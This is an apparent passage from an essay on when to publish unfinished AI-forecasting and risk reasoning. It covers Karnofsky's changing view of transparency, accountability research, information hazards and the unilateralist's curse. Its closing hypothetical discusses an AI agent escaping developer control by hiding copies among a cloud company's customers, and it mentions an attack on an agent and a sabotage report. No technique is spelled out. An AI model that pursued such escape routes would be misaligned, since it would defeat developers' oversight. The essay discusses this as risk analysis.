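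Yudkowsky's post was also unfinished reasoning. He had been giving this account in private and felt guilty that nobody had been able to refute it, so he published his central belief and asked people to try. One of those who tried, a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, reported that many of the funder's staff had expected powerful AI within thirty years and had put the risk above 10%, and that most of the money for AI safety had gone to projects aimed at such cases. These recollections don't settle the matter, but anyone who repeats Yudkowsky's claim now has to address them, which wasn't true when he made it only in conversation.

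Provisional numbers can also spread from one model to the next. The commenter who admired Cotra's report had urged people to stop averaging her model with others and base all their forecasts on versions of it. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model also used a figure for algorithms that was much too low. In 2025 someone reran the extension with measured values, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030. If everyone had followed the commenter's advice, they might all have made the same mistake, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

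Journalists can misread even careful forecasts. Around the start of 2026, newspapers including the Guardian compared the year in the title of AI 2027, which its forecasters had considered the single most likely year, with the median from a newer model. The forecasters had moved their dates somewhat later, but by less than that comparison suggested.

Publishing early also leaves a dated record that people can check later. Kokotajlo's old posts and forecasts allowed his colleagues to reconstruct his median year for AGI, which went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 in late 2022, then back to about 2030 in late 2025. They found no numbers from before 2018, although he had been thinking about the subject since 2013. Lifland's record shows that his median moved from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, but he has forgotten exactly why. A dated record also lets readers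 give Cotra's draft credit for predicting in 2020 that training a single model would cost $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, superforecasters still expected the largest training runs of 2024 to cost $35 million.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, at first believed strongly in openness. In 2007 he accused large foundations of "mind-blowing arrogance" for keeping their reasoning confidential. He thought useful knowledge was spread widely and nobody could predict who would have it, so a funder should publish as much as possible and invite everyone to respond. He also thought foundations had little to lose by publishing, since they didn't answer to the public.

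By the time he wrote *Challenges of Transparency*, Karnofsky (2014) had a better idea of the drawbacks of publishing. He explained that readers trusted GiveWell because any claim they checked held up, so one careless page could damage their trust in the rest. Writing about a grant also meant writing about the organisation that received it, which might object. GiveWell often spent weeks or months getting a text from draft to publication. He now understood why other foundations published so little. But he still thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, partly because much of the work of writing for the public went into checking his own thinking.

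Two years later, in a 2016 update, Open Philanthropy announced that it would stop writing in detail about every grant. Its reasons for funding something now depended on long conversations with experts, which were hard to reproduce in writing. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the risks of advanced AI, and they still only outlined the case. Because general readers couldn't see the whole argument, few of them had helpful criticisms. The staff had also begun to write separate internal documents, so public ones no longer helped them keep track of their own reasoning.

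In his February 2017 essay *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that after nearly a decade of publishing detailed reasoning, he could think of few cases, especially in recent years, in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed his colleagues' views. They had often changed their minds, sometimes with the help of criticism, but the useful criticism came from a small number of people who followed the work closely and usually knew the staff. Comments from others tended to make reasonable points that the staff had already heard, or were hard to understand. He granted that the critics may sometimes have been right and that he may have failed to learn from them.

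He also offered a less flattering explanation. As an outsider he had valued openness because he wanted information, and as an insider he could get the information anyway. He thought this was part of the reason but not the main part. A commenter was more suspicious, arguing that people often consider fewer changes of course as they grow older and more powerful, and that they always have a good story about why.

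His experience is the best evidence available on how much unexpected public comments help, but it is about polished work. Colleagues and grantees had already found many of a page's mistakes during weeks of review, so strangers had fewer left to find than they would in a rough draft. But strangers know even less of the background to a rough draft, and he blamed their unhelpful comments mainly on not knowing the background.

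If 200 strangers read a draft and each has a 1% chance of raising an important new point, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. At 0.1% each, the chance is 18%. His experience over the decade suggests that the rate for his work was closer to 0.1%. The rate may have been higher for AI 2027, since titotal's critique found errors that the forecasters then corrected. But titotal was hardly a casual reader, because he had spent a long time on the code.

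### What readers gain

Many who replied to Karnofsky accepted his account of the benefits and drawbacks of publishing for him, but thought he had left out those for other people. One compared Open Philanthropy to an academic, whose early publications mainly help the academic, by bringing feedback and a reputation. Established academics gain less from publishing, but their work is more useful to readers because they know more. Others reported that Open Philanthropy's published research had saved them months of work.

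Another reply was that public writing creates the insiders Karnofsky had found so useful. Someone reads a post, becomes interested, learns the subject and eventually writes to the author privately. If Karnofsky counts that person as an insider, he gives public writing no credit for the good advice that follows. He agreed that this had happened in some cases. He thought it was a reason to publish enough to interest such people, but not to explain every decision or answer every critic. He had already worried in the essay about where the next generation of informed critics would come from if all the serious conversations happened in private.

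Not all the commenters wanted more openness. One estimated that 80% of the useful feedback they had received came from 5% of the people who gave it. Another had asked a foundation for permission to post its grant write-ups, and the foundation had refused for much the same reasons Karnofsky gave. That commenter regretted that authors publish less because people expect them to answer criticism. Karnofsky partly avoided this problem by answering selectively. He also showed drafts to the people he was writing about, told them when he intended to publish, and made clear that they could correct him but could not stop publication.

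One critic told him that his writing had become too vague for anyone to dispute. He denied that this was his aim, and added that public writing had on balance helped his reputation and had done Open Philanthropy little harm so far. He feared harm from less careful writing, so his caution was mostly a response to risks he could imagine, and we can't tell how often they would have come true.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, makes a more general case for public discussion in *Why I Prefer Public Conversations* (2012). He gives six reasons in rough order of importance. The first three are that strangers can find a public discussion through a search engine, authors can link to it instead of repeating themselves, and it is easy to search. The fourth is unexpected feedback, the fifth is preservation for the future, and the sixth, offered mostly as a joke, is that an AI might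 read it all and learn something about ethics. The first three reasons still hold even if Karnofsky is right about unexpected feedback. *Comment, Don't Message* (2019), by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, applies the same thinking to replies. A comment under a post may answer a question for someone who reads it years later, while an email helps only one person.

Tomasik also notes that readers who spend time on a weak draft can't spend it on something better, so he puts his less useful essays on a separate page. He warns that people who feel pressure to produce something may force disappointing results into a publishable form. But he thinks authors should hesitate less to publish new ideas than to publish another introduction to old ones.

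### Whether a public statement makes a belief harder to revise

Researchers who publish early may become attached to what they said. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tested a simple version of this in 1955. About a hundred students judged which of three lines matched another line in length, after learning that other people had all chosen the same wrong answer. Some students had first written down their own judgement, either on a signed sheet for the experimenter, on an unsigned sheet they would throw away, or on a toy pad they wiped clean after each round.

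Students who wrote nothing went along with the wrong majority most often. Writing on paper greatly reduced these errors, and signing the sheet seemed to add little. Writing on the erasable pad also helped, but less. So the commitment came mostly from writing an answer down, and a private notebook of credences may have some of the same effect as a public post.

In that experiment, however, the students who stuck to their first answer were right. The majority gave them only a false report of what it saw, with no argument. This is good evidence that writing down a judgement early protects people against copying others, which is the danger in an information cascade. It doesn't show that someone who has published a 10% estimate of the risk of catastrophe will resist a good argument for 2%.

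Later work on accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself, is closer to that case. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People think most self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, and more about how people reached their answer than about the answer itself. People who know the audience's views tend to drift towards them, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right.

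In an experiment published in 1989, Tetlock and two colleagues found three reactions among people who expected to defend their political opinions to a stranger. Participants who didn't know the stranger's views considered more of the arguments on both sides. Those who knew the stranger's politics shifted their stated opinions to match. But when people had to state their opinions before listing their thoughts, the prospect of defending those opinions made their thinking more rigid and defensive.

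These were mostly short studies of people with little at stake, so they probably don't measure how strongly a researcher will defend a report that took her a year. Cotra and Carlsmith both revised their published estimates by large amounts within about two years, which shows that the effect can be overcome. The finding about the order of events does seem to apply to researchers. A researcher has a motive to look for faults in her reasoning if she tells informed critics at the start that she will publish it, but she has a motive to defend her estimate if she announces 10% before hearing from them. Where she publishes also matters, because she can easily guess what readers of a forum for worried people or a blog for sceptics will want to hear. Labelling a number as provisional may weaken the commitment, much as the erasable pad did, but nobody seems to have tested this with forecasts.

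### Information that could do harm

Publishing can cause harm even when the information is true. Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for this risk in a 2011 paper, and several of his categories matter for AI. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or working code for an attack. A general idea can be dangerous even without details, because people who learn that something is possible may decide it is worth trying. Someone can also do harm just by drawing attention to an idea that is already public. In a 1999 memo, an al-Qaeda leader wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them.

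Most reasoning about the probability of catastrophe contains no instructions for causing one, but publishing it can draw attention to AI. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. According to the commenter, the speakers took seriously the possibility that powerful AI would arrive soon, but didn't want to say so openly because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. Outsiders can't check this recollection because the talk was confidential. If it is accurate, those who deferred to Open Philanthropy's published views were missing part of what its advisers believed.

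In November 2018 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced that the institute would keep most new research results private unless someone specifically decided to release them. He thought insights into how to build AI that people can understand and control might also help others build powerful AI sooner. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. Because privacy was now the default, keeping a result private didn't mean the institute considered it dangerous.

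At the end of 2020 the institute reported that the main research programmes it had kept private had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had much hope in them. By 2024 it had put public communication and policy ahead of technical research, and Soares's 2026 talk at Harvard is an example of that communication. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, since most research on this problem fails. But outsiders couldn't point out mistakes in work they had never seen, and they still can't learn much from what went wrong.

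Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that evaluation teams should publish more about what language models can do, especially when used as agents. He had founded the organisation whose evaluation team became METR. He accepted that publishing would attract investment and might speed up progress, but he thought it would still reduce the risk overall, because developers and governments can prepare only for abilities they know about. He also thought agents built from language models were relatively safe, because people can read many of their intermediate steps. In his view, if developers neglected such agents, the unused potential would build up, and someone could later release it all at once with stronger models.

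The second half of his argument is easier to dispute than the first. Someone who thinks safety research mainly needs more time will see any acceleration as a serious loss, and the Hugging Face attack showed that people may read an agent's messages only after the damage is done. His argument also applies much better to measurements of a model's capabilities than to instructions for increasing them.

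By 2025 and 2026, companies and evaluators were often giving some readers more of a document than others. Anthropic, for example, removed passages from its public sabotage report but let METR read them. This allows some outside criticism of the hidden parts, but only from people the company chooses.

### When any one person can publish

Suppose ten researchers each discover the same dangerous technique, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes. Even if none of them is reckless, the decision falls to whoever most underestimates the danger. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

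| People who could publish | Chance of release if one person is enough | Chance of release if two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | none |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% |

They recommend that each person give weight to what the others would decide. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a technique is safe to release, and that she and her colleagues each judge such things correctly 90% of the time. If she judges it safe, her confidence should rise to 90%. If she then learns that two colleagues have independently judged it harmful, her confidence should drop to 10%. But she has to know that they considered the question. If they kept quiet because they never thought of the technique, their silence isn't evidence about its danger.

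The same arithmetic can work against openness. Suppose a release would be beneficial, each of ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, and any of them can block it. Then there is a 65% chance that it stays secret. Giving everyone a veto prevents some harmful releases but also blocks some beneficial ones, so it makes sense only where releasing something harmful would be much worse than withholding something beneficial. This is true of a method for making a virus more deadly, but probably not of a new argument that AI risk is 5% rather than 10%.

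Secrecy also makes the individual judgements worse. The calculation assumes that the ten people make their mistakes independently, but members of a small group who discuss a subject only with each other are likely to make the same ones. If all ten rely on the same false assumption, asking the other nine adds nothing. And if they wrongly believe that an argument is dangerous, they may never find out, because the people who could correct them aren't allowed to hear it. Anthropic's mistaken claim about the training pressure on its models' written reasoning came to light only because METR could ask about a passage that the public hadn't seen. A group that keeps something secret should show it to at least one informed outsider, preferably someone who expects to disagree.

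### One unfinished argument, three ways to handle it

Nora estimated a 15% chance that an agent will escape its developer's control by the end of 2030. She got this by multiplying a 60% chance that agents improve faster than defences by a 25% chance of an escape if they do. She now has a half-finished argument that the 25% should be 40%, because copies of an agent could hide among a cloud company's ordinary customers. That would raise her estimate to 24%. One passage in the argument describes a specific way to get past such a company's checks. She can wait and work on the argument alone, post it now labelled as a draft, or first send it to a few critics.

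Suppose there is a 30% chance that a researcher's argument contains a serious mistake (all the numbers here are invented). If it does, she has a 25% chance of finding the mistake by working alone for three months. If she sends the draft to five well-chosen critics for three weeks, each has a 20% chance of finding it, and the chance that at least one does is 67%. If she posts the draft, 200 readers each have a 0.5% chance, and the chance that at least one finds the mistake within a month is 63%.

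| What Nora does | Mistake still there when she publishes | Mistake still there a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone for three months, then posts | 22.5% | 8% |
| Posts a labelled draft now | 30% | 11% |
| Asks five critics, then posts a labelled draft | 10% | 4% |

The 4% is too optimistic, because a mistake that five good critics have missed is probably hard to find. But asking the critics first still looks best. It takes three weeks and cuts from 30% to 10% the chance that a wrong 24% starts to circulate. She should include the security engineer who puts the risk at 3%, and ask for comments before she settles on 24%, so that she has less to defend. If she stopped after the private round, she would avoid misquotation, but other researchers could not use or correct the argument.

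Other circumstances would change the choice. If a government were due to decide on rules for cloud companies in ten days, publishing a labelled draft now might be worth the higher risk of error. If the argument were minor and unlikely to be quoted, the researcher could skip the critics and post it. Waiting alone makes sense mainly if she expects decisive evidence soon, such as results from a test that finishes next month.

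She should decide separately whether to publish the passage about getting past the checks. She shouldn't send it to all five critics, since most can assess her 40% estimate without it. She can show it to the engineer and one outside specialist who doubts that such details are dangerous, and publish it only if both agree with her that it is safe. If all three judge independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly calling it safe, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. If either objects, she can tell the cloud companies about the weakness privately and tell readers that she has left something out.

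When she posts the draft, she dates it and puts the 24% next to the assumption it depends on. She also sets a date six weeks later when she will either correct the number or confirm that she still holds it.
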